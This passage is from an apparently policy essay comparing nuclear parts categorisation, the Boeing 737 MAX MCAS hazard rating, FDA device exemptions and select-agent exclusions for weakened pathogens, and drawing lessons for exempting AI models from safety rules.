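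A fire model would show this immediately, but a plant without one still has to consider fire. For example, it could list everything it relies on to shut down safely after a fire and class all of it as significant. The pump would be on that list, so it would stay in RISC-1 and keep its special treatment, even though nobody had estimated how often the cable room might catch fire.

This method would probably also keep the requirements in place for some equipment that matters only in extremely unlikely fires. To relax them, the plant would need a better analysis.

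The list could still be wrong. The plant might have left the pump out because it assumed staff could restart a main pump by hand, which may be impossible in a room full of smoke. Or it might have moved the backup pump's cables into the same room during a renovation, so the fire would disable that pump too and the plant would need another way to cool the core. The rule therefore requires the analysis to reflect the plant's current state.

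### When a hazard is rare enough to leave out

The rule sets no frequency below which a plant may ignore a hazard, but a low frequency alone can sometimes justify leaving one out. Suppose a dam upstream could fail and flood the plant once in 10 million years. Even if every such flood caused core damage, and only because relaxed parts had failed, relief would add at most one in 10 million to the yearly risk. That is 1% of the allowance in the pump example, so the plant could reasonably leave the flood out without knowing how its equipment would behave underwater.

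The cable-room fire fails this test because its frequency of once in 1,000 years is 100 times the allowance. The plant must then either analyse what the fire would do or keep the special treatment.

Rare hazards can also add up. Twenty hazards that each occur once in a million years would together reach twice the allowance if every occurrence led to core damage. The NRC therefore wants the total risk from modelled and unmodelled events to be small, so a plant can't dismiss each hazard separately without considering the total.

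The rarity of a failure is the weakest reason for relaxing requirements when relaxing them could make the failure more common. A plant can't affect how often earthquakes occur, but it can make a pipe more likely to burst by inspecting or repairing it less carefully. Plants that use the rule therefore classify pipes and other pressure-retaining parts without considering how often they break. According to Biro and colleagues, they assume that the part has already failed and consider only the consequences. A pipe whose rupture would be very dangerous remains classified as significant even if it is in good condition today.

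None of these methods can deal with a hazard that nobody has thought of, because nobody can estimate its frequency. The NRC gives this as one reason for allowing only small increases in risk, which in effect keeps a margin for problems that haven't appeared yet. It could have let plants drop every measure that wasn't strictly necessary for adequate protection, but it chose a stricter policy because of uncertainty and "the continuing emergence of safety issues", even in a mature industry.

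### What a relaxed part must still do

For RISC-3 parts, the relief removes:

- detailed quality assurance rules
- formal tests to prove that equipment can withstand accident conditions or earthquakes
- specific programmes for inspecting, testing and repairing certain equipment
- most of the monitoring that shows whether maintenance is effective
- some leak tests on containment valves and other openings
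- reports to the NRC about events that affect only low-significance parts, and about defects in them

Relaxing the requirements doesn't change what a part must do. A pump under relaxed requirements must still be able to run in an accident or earthquake that its design covers, but the plant has more freedom in how it shows that the pump can. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, requires "reasonable confidence" that the part will work throughout its service life. The NRC describes this as less confidence than special treatment provides.

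The plant must periodically inspect and test parts with relaxed requirements and fix problems in good time. If a problem is serious, for example because it could affect many parts, the plant must also find the cause and prevent a repeat. At least once every two refuelling outages, it must review changes to the plant and experience from the whole industry, then update the risk model and the parts' classes where necessary. If it discovers a significant danger, it can't wait for the next scheduled review.

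The failure rates that the plant assumed in its risk estimate when it applied for relief also serve as a warning level. If parts under relaxed requirements start to fail about that often, or more often, the plant must improve their treatment or reconsider their class. This is a useful condition for ending relief because the plant sets the warning level before it knows how the parts will perform.

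The relief can be narrow, as it is for leak tests. The NRC dropped these tests only for certain low-significance valves and openings, including those up to one inch in diameter. Earlier research had found that containment leakage would typically have to reach about 100 times the permitted rate before it significantly increased risk. But the valves must still be able to close in an accident, and the plant must check this periodically, using inspections and tests of its choice. The NRC rejected an industry commenter's argument that a plant could drop the leak tests without considering whether the valves would close.

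Ending the event reports is harder to defend. The NRC argued that plants would treat relaxed parts so differently that a report from one might not help another. But different plants may buy the same faulty motor, and the others could learn of the fault from one plant's report before their own motors fail. When commenters pointed to existing ways of sharing experience, the NRC itself noted that the rule would end some of those programmes for relaxed parts. Plants must still consider industry experience in their regular reviews, but less of it will be available.

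### Objections to the rule

The NRC received 26 sets of comments on its May 2003 proposal. State organisations and public interest groups mainly thought it required too little of plants, while the industry mainly thought it required too much.

The most important disagreement was over whether the NRC should require a risk model that covered internal and external events in all operating modes. States and public interest groups supported stronger requirements. The industry replied that the rest of the process already dealt with whatever the model left out. The NRC sided with the industry, mainly because plants without a full model would have to keep more parts in the significant classes.

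This reply is convincing if the other methods err on the side of caution. The critics' version would have been easier to check, but it would have excluded most plants at the time. The NRC would also have gained little by withholding relief from parts that were rated unimportant even under a cautious method.

The groups also wanted the NRC to approve each plant's new treatment of parts under relaxed requirements in advance, but the NRC refused. It approves how a plant sorts its parts, then relies on the plant's monitoring and on NRC inspections of a sample of plants. Safety therefore depends heavily on the sorting, and the industry's comments gave some reason for concern about the treatment. Some companies thought that switching a pump on or moving a valve would show that it could do its job in an accident. The NRC answered that operating experience had shown otherwise, since a valve may move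 easily under normal conditions but jam under the pressure of an accident.

In response, the NRC removed the rule's detailed instructions for treating parts under relaxed requirements, but made the rule stricter by requiring that treatment to match what the plant had assumed when sorting the parts. For example, a plant that assumes its valves will stay reliable can't drop the maintenance that keeps them reliable.

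Some commenters said there was plenty of evidence that ordinary commercial parts fail about as often as those with special treatment. If so, the relief would barely reduce safety. But the NRC declined to draw broad conclusions from the study they cited, which it had not formally reviewed.

The industry also objected to having to apply for a change to a plant's licence, which one commenter said would discourage plants from using the rule. The NRC kept this requirement because it would have to use judgement to decide whether a plant's model was good enough. Once the NRC has approved a plant's method, the plant can apply it to other systems without asking again.

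### Experience since 2004

Plant operators were slow to use the rule. The NRC approved the pilot application, from the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in December 2014, ten years after the rule took effect. Approvals have continued, and Biro and colleagues list one for the Donald C. Cook plant in 2025. These approvals show that operators find the relief worth having, but not whether parts fail more often under the relaxed requirements, which is what critics of the rule most wanted to know.

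The guidance has been revised partly because a cautious default can leave almost no requirements to relax. When plants tried an early method for classifying pipes and other pressure-retaining parts, nearly all of the parts were classed as significant. The Arkansas Nuclear One plant developed a less restrictive version, which the NRC approved in 2009. Every plant that had applied to use the 2004 rule by July 2025 relied on this version.

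That month, the NRC approved a further simplification from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research organisation. The method starts with a standard list of pressure-retaining parts that always count as significant, then adds a search for others that matter at the particular plant. Its risk limits are less conservative than those of the Arkansas method, so a plant can relax requirements for more parts. Before using it, a plant must have strong programmes against corrosion and erosion, the most likely ways for pipes to deteriorate. It must also evaluate its protection against internal flooding and keep its risk model up to date.

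As of 8 July 2026, that year's overhaul of American nuclear regulations had not amended the rule. The Code of Federal Regulations on that date lists only the 2004 notice as the rule's source, and a plant's risk model still has to cover only internal events at full power.

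## Aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX and a hazard rated too low

Nuclear plants sort their parts by how much each contributes to the risk of an accident, whereas aircraft makers rate each failure by the worst effect it could have. A lower rating brings fewer safeguards. On the 737 MAX, Boeing rated a malfunction of a flight-control function called MCAS as "major", the second-lowest of four categories. The malfunction contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

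### How a rating sets the safeguards

An aircraft maker starts with a *functional hazard assessment*. For each function, engineers consider what would happen if it stopped working or acted when it shouldn't, and put the effect in a category. Makers of large airliners generally work to these limits:

| Category | Worst effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
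| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too overloaded to perform its tasks reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft can't continue to fly and land safely | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The letters come from the industry's software standard, DO-178C. Level C software has to meet only slightly fewer objectives than level A software, 62 rather than 71, but it needs far less independent checking. Someone other than the developer has to check 30 of the objectives at level A and only five at level C.

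The category also affects how many copies of a component an aircraft needs. Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours. One sensor is just reliable enough if the effect is major, but if the effect is catastrophic, the maker needs a second sensor or some other protection, because the rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Two independent sensors would both go wrong in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

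Whether a failure is major or hazardous depends heavily on the pilots. It may be major if they can cope with the extra work, but it is hazardous if they might be too busy or distressed to do their jobs properly. To choose the category, engineers therefore have to predict how pilots will behave as well as assess the equipment's reliability.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is an update of the 737 Next Generation, with larger engines. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this.

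MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying manually with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor showed a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If they did and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds.

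### How Boeing arrived at "major"

Boeing's pilots tested an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. Engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have, and the pilots corrected the movement. Boeing told the NTSB that it was studying how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. It therefore didn't simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shakes the control column.

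Boeing's rating relied on four assumptions, which were consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

- Pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- They don't need exceptional skill or strength.
- They immediately remove the extra force on the controls, for example by moving the stabiliser back.
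- They follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, later examined these assumptions. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), shows that they depended heavily on how quickly pilots reacted. Boeing allowed pilots four seconds to respond, a figure that manufacturers commonly derive from FAA guidance by adding one second to notice a problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in four seconds, and Boeing expected pilots to overcome this easily.

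The panel found no studies to support these times. The FAA had written the guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. In a NASA study, airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event.

Boeing did rate an MCAS failure as hazardous for flight outside the normal range of conditions. That rating would ordinarily limit the failure's probability to one in 10 million per hour. But Boeing's analysis also assumed only a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions. This allowed MCAS to malfunction as often as once in 10,000 hours, which is ten times the usual limit for a *major* failure, a less severe category. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this wasn't standard practice and that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

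### The change in 2016

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and let it move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to low speeds. The new maximum was 2.5 degrees, according to AirInsight, which quotes the Indonesian investigators of the first crash.

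This made the assumed reaction time much more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would reach the old limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds, so even a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face no more than that from one activation. Under the new limit of 2.5 degrees, a pilot who responded in four seconds would face about 1.1 degrees, but one who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5.

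Boeing reconsidered the rating. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the revised function in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the same category. The pilots considered the low-speed malfunction minor, and Boeing treated the high-speed case, which had barely changed, as the critical one. AirlineRatings reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing never tested the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator, which is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's account.

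The formal analysis failed more clearly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing didn't update its system safety assessment after adding the low-speed function. The panel saw no documented safety analysis of any later version of the MCAS software requirements, although the FAA certified the aircraft two revisions later.

Boeing's analysis of combined failures had a similar gap. It covered a case in which one angle-of-attack sensor gave no reading and the other gave a false one. Because Boeing already rated this case catastrophic, the worst category, it didn't examine a single false reading separately or revisit the analysis when it added MCAS. But a single false reading is far more likely than both failures together, and MCAS had made it much more dangerous.

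### How the rating affected the design and its review

The low rating made it easier for Boeing to rely on one sensor. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that a "major" rating didn't require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. MCAS was part of an existing single-channel system and didn't compare the two sensors. Boeing also hadn't limited its power enough to keep the effects of a false reading within that rating.

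A catastrophic rating would have ruled out this design, because a single failure could trigger MCAS. A slightly higher rating might not have. The Joint Authorities Technical Review got the impression that Boeing used hazard assessments to document designs it had already chosen.

The FAA might have caught the problem, but it knew too little about MCAS. Boeing split its description of the function across several documents, and the FAA handed much of the review to Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the agency. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but later delegated those too. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45. The panel believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

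Boeing's engineers also didn't consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already used a version of it. The panel disagreed, because the two versions differed in important ways. Comparing an AI model with a reference model could likewise miss important differences.

### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The control column began to shake during take-off, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it and briefly extended the flaps, which stopped MCAS. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew didn't fully counter the last few activations, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on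 board.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They stopped MCAS by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor, then turned the stabiliser by hand until they landed. Boeing's expectation that a crew could recover therefore had some basis. But MCAS activated several times before this crew worked out what was happening, and the problem returned when they switched the motor back on at one point.

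After the crash, the FAA told pilots to use this procedure. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently switched off the motor, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so the crew had to keep pulling on the control column. Moving the stabiliser by hand takes more force when an aircraft flies fast and the stabiliser is far from its proper position. Flight recorder data suggest that the crew later switched the motor back on. MCAS then activated again, and all 157 people on board died. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* counts four activations during the six-minute flight.

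The NTSB found that the pilots on these three flights responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

### Which mistakes a rule on untested hazards would have caught

If the FAA had allowed the lighter safeguards of a major rating only for hazards that Boeing had adequately tested, that rule would most clearly have caught the failure to consider a false sensor reading and all the alarms it would set off. Nobody had tested pilots in that situation, so Boeing would have had to test it or keep stronger safeguards, such as comparing the two sensors.

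Even so, the rule would have had to define the hazard carefully. Boeing had tested an unwanted MCAS activation, so it would have met a rule that required only that test. The rule would have had to require Boeing to examine what could cause the activation and what else the pilots would be dealing with at the same time.

Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Boeing never considered repeated MCAS activation in simulator tests. Boeing did consider it on paper, and concluded that several activations were no worse than one because pilots would fully correct each before the next. But if MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilot moves it back by only two, half a degree remains. After five such activations, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of position, the same as after one uncorrected activation. A rule that required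 a test would have exposed this problem, which might go unnoticed under a rule that accepted a written argument.

The assumption about reaction times would have been harder to catch, because Boeing could point to simulator tests and FAA guidance. But the tests didn't show how pilots would react when surprised. As with nuclear risk models, repeating the analysis without assuming quick human action would have helped. If Boeing had rated MCAS on the assumption that pilots took ten seconds to respond, or didn't fully correct each activation, it would have seen how much the rating depended on a quick and full response.

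A rule on untested hazards would have helped least with the 2016 change to MCAS, because Boeing had already assessed the system and had rechecked its hazard rating in a simulator. Reopening the whole assessment would have required a separate condition that ends the relief when the product changes, like the one attached to some medical device exemptions.

### What the investigators recommended and what changed

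The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. Where safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond to a failure immediately and correctly, it wanted Boeing and the makers of all other US-certified airliners to consider every alarm that might accompany the failure. If pilots might respond differently, the makers should improve the design, procedures or training. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop better ways of testing such assumptions, and to develop systems that tell pilots which problem to deal with first.

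The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted broader changes to the rules. Under the existing rules, the maker of an updated aircraft had to reassess only the parts it had changed and any parts those changes affected. MCAS didn't affect the angle-of-attack sensors, so they fell outside the review even though they could affect MCAS. The panel recommended also reviewing anything that could affect a changed part, and examining the aircraft and its crew as a whole.

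Some of the panel's members also recommended that the FAA examine every major hazard where safety relied mainly on pilots' actions, to see whether it might be catastrophic. This is a good way to find ratings that are too low without redoing every assessment. They also wanted makers to point out new functions early, whatever their initial hazard rating, so that the FAA wouldn't overlook a function because it was rated low.

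Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once each time they show a high angle. The FAA (2021) lists the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require a system safety assessment for each significant change to an existing airliner design, and an update after each later significant change. The assessment must cover effects on the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers must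 also tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command.

These provisions address the MAX's problems quite directly, although the FAA decides which changes are significant. A maker that describes a new function as a small extension of an old one could still receive less scrutiny than it should. The law still lets company employees act on the FAA's behalf, but it gives the FAA more control over them.

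In August 2024 the FAA adopted a new rule on system safety assessments. The rule sets separate requirements for major, hazardous and catastrophic failures, which had mostly been distinguished only in guidance, and applies more consistent criteria across an aircraft's systems. It also covers hidden failures, which go unnoticed until something else fails. An advisory group had proposed such changes about two decades earlier, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to speed them up. Clearer categories help only if the manufacturer judges a failure's effect correctly, so the 2020 law's requirement to use realistic response times addresses the MCAS error more directly.

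### How far the comparison applies to AI

Aircraft makers have much better evidence about failures than AI developers do. Airlines use the same parts for millions of hours and record when they break, so a maker can estimate how often a sensor will fail. An airliner also operates within known limits of speed and altitude, with a trained crew. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable limits, and nobody can give a credible hourly probability that it will help someone build a weapon. AI regulators could match safeguards to the worst plausible effect, as aviation does, but they couldn't enforce a maximum probability of one in 10 million per hour.

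However, the MCAS rating failed because it wrongly predicted how pilots would respond when surprised by an automatic system they didn't understand, and aviation also had poor evidence about this. AI developers face the same problem whenever they rely on a user or employee to notice and stop an agent that is doing something wrong. A developer that cites human supervision as a reason for lighter safeguards should test that supervision with ordinary users who aren't expecting a failure.

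The crashes don't show how often low ratings are wrong. Investigators examined this rating because two aircraft crashed, and nobody investigates the many "major" ratings that turn out to be correct. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that the world averaged one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, so the certification process works well most of the time.

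## Medical devices and weakened pathogens: exemptions that end when the product changes

Boeing kept its low hazard rating for MCAS after making the function about four times as powerful. Two American schemes try to prevent this kind of mistake by specifying which changes end an exemption. One excuses makers of simple medical devices from notifying the government before they sell a new product. The other frees laboratories from strict security rules when they work with weakened strains of dangerous pathogens.

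### How most simple devices avoid review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices are subject only to general controls, the basic duties that apply to almost every device. Class II devices are also subject to special controls, which FDA writes for a particular type of device. These can include performance tests. Class III devices typically need FDA's approval before anyone can sell them.

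The maker of a new device that doesn't need approval must normally notify FDA at least 90 days before selling it, according to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014). FDA then checks whether the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, much as the EU code compares a new AI model with a reference model.

Most class I device types and some class II types are exempt from this notification, and FDA chooses them type by type. After a change in the law, FDA reviewed every class I type and published a list of exempt ones in February 1998 (FDA, *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification Requirements; Class I Devices*, 2001). For a later group of class II types, it proposed a list in March 2017, took comments for 60 days and finalized the list in July (FDA, *Exemptions From Premarket Notification for Class I and Class II Devices*, 2019).

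The exemption removes only the notification requirement. The maker generally still has to register with the FDA, list its products, label them properly, follow manufacturing quality rules, and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

### Changes that end a device's exemption

The regulations repeat the same clause for each group of devices, for example at 21 CFR 862.9 for chemistry tests. Under the version in eCFR's *Limitations of exemptions from section 510(k)*, the exemption covers a device only if it has "existing or reasonably foreseeable characteristics" of the devices already sold within its type. The maker must notify FDA after all if:

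- the device has a new intended use, which includes selling it to the public when only health professionals used it before
- it works by a fundamentally different technology
- it is a laboratory test for one of nine listed purposes, such as screening for cancer, managing diabetes or testing at the bedside

A company that sells an exempt surgical knife could probably give it a more comfortable handle without notifying FDA, but it would have to notify FDA about a version that cuts with a laser. The laser version would lose the exemption even if it were safer than the blade, because FDA can infer little about lasers from its experience with blades.

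The list of laboratory tests removes some products from the exemption even if they haven't changed. A wrong result from one of these tests could lead to a missed cancer or a dangerous dose of insulin, so the clause limits the exemption for laboratory tests to those whose errors wouldn't be associated with high rates of illness or death.

### Surgical staplers that should not have been exempt

The clause can't help if FDA exempted the wrong type in the first place. For years, FDA treated staplers that surgeons use inside the body as class I devices, along with other manual surgical instruments. Between January 2011 and March 2018, it received more than 41,000 reports about internal staplers and their staples, including reports of over 9,000 serious injuries and 366 deaths, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA tightens regulations, broadens oversight of surgical staplers, implantable staples*.

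These figures don't show how often staplers fail, because surgeons use staplers in a great many operations and a report doesn't prove that the device caused the death. But they were enough for FDA to call a public meeting of its advisers in May 2019. In October 2021, FDA moved internal staplers to class II and required makers to notify it before selling them, as its *Surgical Staplers and Staples* explains. Two large makers, Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic, supported the change, MedTech Dive reports.

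Staplers that close skin wounds stayed exempt because FDA had no evidence that they needed stricter rules. RAPS's *FDA Proposes Reclassifying Surgical Staplers* describes FDA's proposed special controls for internal staplers, including tests of performance, sterility and how easily surgeons can use them.

FDA discovered the mistake because makers of exempt staplers still had to report incidents. Without those reports, it would have had much less reason to look at staplers again. But this protection was slow, since more than three years passed between the end of the period FDA analysed and its final order.

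### What FDA released in January 2026

FDA also offers a much broader kind of relief, which it extended in two guidance documents on 6 January 2026. The first, *General Wellness* (2026), concerns wellness products such as fitness trackers and relaxation apps. Under this guidance, FDA doesn't intend to examine whether a low-risk wellness product is a medical device or, if it is one, whether its maker carries out ordinary duties such as incident reporting.

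A product qualifies if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it presents a low risk. It can't pierce the skin, be an implant, or use a technology, such as a laser, that may endanger people without specific controls.

The main change concerns wearable sensors. In July 2025, FDA sent a warning letter to the company WHOOP over a feature that estimated blood pressure, partly because WHOOP had advertised "medical grade" insights, according to the National Law Review. In September, FDA stated that blood pressure devices were not low-risk wellness products, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices* notes. Four months later, the new guidance gave a wristband that estimates blood pressure as an example of a product that qualifies, provided its values are validated, and the maker's own tests can count as validation.

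The second document covers software that advises health professionals. Under a 2016 law, such software isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
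3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

FDA's 2022 guidance required clinical decision support software to offer a list of options. The January 2026 version lets it give a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA still considers software that gives a single recommendation a device, but won't enforce the device rules against it if it meets the other conditions. FDA replaced the guidance again on 29 January but kept the same four conditions.

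| Outside FDA's active oversight | Still regulated |
|---|---|
| Wristband that estimates blood pressure for fitness, with validated values | The same wristband, advertised as "medical grade" |
| Optical sensor that estimates blood sugar for wellness, with validated values | Sensor that uses tiny needles to do the same |
| Software that suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Software that analyses the scan itself |
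| Software that suggests the one suitable drug for a patient | Software that advises on a decision too urgent for the doctor to check |

The wellness policy depends heavily on what the maker claims. A wristband loses its relief if its maker names a disease or tells users to take a particular medical action, but users don't always read the label. Someone with high blood pressure may see a reassuring number and skip a check-up. FDA warns that a product's inclusion in the policy doesn't show that it is safe or effective.

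Reviewing every fitness tracker like a medical device would be excessive. The guidance also allows a wristband to suggest seeing a doctor, and some people will discover a health problem that way. But ending enforcement of incident reporting is hard to justify. If a popular wristband gave falsely reassuring readings, FDA would lack the kind of reports that exposed the problem with staplers.

Lawyers have also criticised how FDA made these changes. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual to make such substantial changes without asking for public comment first. Covington says FDA didn't define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but that doesn't explain why FDA skipped consultation. Anyone can still send comments,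 but FDA may not act on them until it next revises the documents.

Neither document mentions AI, although FDA presented both as support for AI innovation. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that questions remain about generative AI products. A chatbot that promises to reduce stress has a wellness purpose and doesn't pierce the skin. Its risk level depends on whether it may endanger users without specific controls. FDA's examples of products that fail this test all involve physical dangers, such as burns, infection and radiation, so a company could easily conclude that emotional dependence doesn't count as a danger.

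For decision-support software, at least, the law lets the government return a kind of software to FDA's oversight even if the software hasn't changed. The government can do this, after public notice and comment, if the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### How a weakened pathogen leaves the list

The rules for pathogens start from the opposite default. Two laws from 2002 require the US government to list pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture control who may possess, use or transfer these "select agents". Anyone who wants access must provide fingerprints for an FBI security check, according to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

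A mutant of a listed pathogen stays on the list, even if it is harmless, until the government excludes it. To have a weakened strain excluded, a laboratory applies in writing with scientific evidence. The government decides whether the strain poses a severe threat, replies in writing, and publishes any exclusion it grants.

One such strain, SCHU S4 ΔclpB, is a candidate vaccine against tularaemia, a serious bacterial disease. Its developers deleted one gene that the bacterium needs to grow and cause disease, then compared the strain with an older vaccine strain that the government had already excluded and that researchers had studied in people. *Modern Development and Production of a New Live Attenuated Bacterial Vaccine* reports that the new strain killed fewer mice when they inhaled it and caused similar or less skin damage. It also didn't regain the ability to cause severe disease after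 passing through animals or growing alongside a strain that still had the gene, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions*. The new strain's exclusion took effect in November 2014.

This comparison measured the danger in question against that of an existing strain. SB 1047 would have let a developer compare AI models by general capability instead, which is more like judging how dangerous a bacterium is by how well it grows in a dish.

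Exclusions can be very narrow. In 2007 the programme excluded a laboratory hybrid of two viruses, made from one strain of eastern equine encephalitis virus, but the exclusion doesn't cover hybrids made from other strains. For certain weakened plague bacteria, a laboratory has to confirm the right mutation with a genetic test, because a different mutation can give the same result in the usual colour test.

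An excluded strain also remains subject to other rules, such as federal research guidelines and permits.

### When a strain regains its virulence

If manipulating an excluded strain restores or enhances its virulence, the resulting strain is a select agent again. The laboratory must then follow all the rules, including the requirement to get approval before certain experiments, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*.

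The government applied this clause in 2024 to Candid No. 1, a vaccine strain of the virus that causes Argentine haemorrhagic fever. It had excluded the strain in 2003 because Argentina had safely vaccinated agricultural workers with it, and because 20 vaccinated monkeys in a study stayed healthy after exposure to the dangerous virus, while three of four unvaccinated ones died. In March 2024 researchers published evidence that altered versions of the vaccine strain caused more severe disease in laboratory animals. A committee of federal experts reviewed the new evidence, and in May CDC determined that the altered versions were select agents, as it announced in *Select Agent*. The original vaccine strain is still excluded.

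The Department of Agriculture went further with a weakened strain of African swine fever virus, which it had excluded in April 2020. Studies that its experts didn't have at the time showed that the strain could make pigs ill again after researchers adapted it to a different type of cell. The department's animal health agency, APHIS, therefore withdrew the exclusion for the strain itself, including unaltered samples (*Notice of Withdrawal of Select Agent Regulatory Exclusion for African Swine Fever*, 2024).

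The agency received the evidence in February 2024 and, that same month, told every laboratory known to have the strain that the full rules now applied. Under the EU code, a company can have six months to respond when a reference model loses its status. The agency could act quickly more easily because it was able to contact the laboratories. Nobody has a comparable list of everyone who has downloaded an AI model.

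### Relief for one described thing

In both schemes, an exemption covers a product as described and doesn't automatically extend to modified versions. The laser version of the exempt knife needs a notification, and the altered vaccine strain is a select agent, but the originals keep their exemptions. SB 1047 was much looser about modifications, since a customer could usually fine-tune an exempt AI model without ending its exemption.

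The government, rather than the beneficiary, also describes what is exempt. FDA defines the exempt types of device, and the government decides on each pathogen strain after an application. A device maker still judges whether its own product fits a type, but it can't redefine the type to include a laser. FDA's wellness policy gives companies more freedom because its description is so general that they largely classify themselves.

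A device maker that switches from a blade to a laser loses its exemption, and it knows without running a test that it has made the switch. The pathogen exemption ends if a manipulation of any kind restores the strain's virulence, but a laboratory may not know that this has happened until somebody infects an animal.

A clause like the one for devices could miss a chatbot fine-tuned on virology papers, because the fine-tuning may change neither the intended use nor the basic technology. A clause like the one for pathogens would cover the new model, but only if someone tested it. A rule for AI could combine them by requiring new tests after certain recognisable changes, such as training on biological data, and restoring the full duties if those tests or later research revealed a dangerous ability.

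### A death from an excluded plague strain

In September 2009 a 60-year-old researcher in Chicago died of plague after working with an excluded strain called KIM D27. CDC's *Fatal Laboratory-Acquired Infection with an Attenuated Yersinia pestis Strain* describes the case as the first known death from a laboratory infection with weakened plague bacteria.

The strain is weak because it can't easily obtain iron inside the body. The government had excluded this group of strains in 2003, partly because doctors had used some of them for years as live human vaccines without significant plague-related problems.

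The CDC checked whether the weakened bacteria had become more dangerous in the laboratory. Fewer than 3% of mice died after injections of up to 100 million bacteria, while 100 or fewer bacteria of a fully virulent strain killed half the mice. The weakened strain had therefore not regained its virulence, so the lapse clause didn't apply.

The researcher turned out to have haemochromatosis, an inherited disorder that makes the body store too much iron. Investigators found no evidence that he knew. CDC suggests that the extra iron may have made up for the bacteria's weakness. This isn't proven, and he also had diabetes, which can make bacterial infections worse. But a study from the 1950s had found that injecting animals with iron made such strains more virulent, so the danger was known in principle decades before the exclusion. The evidence for the exclusion came mainly from people and animals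 without the disorder.

Ordinary precautions had also failed. The researcher didn't always wear gloves when handling the bacteria and had missed some of his safety training. Neither the clinic he visited nor the hospital recorded his occupation, and the hospital learned about his laboratory work only after he died.

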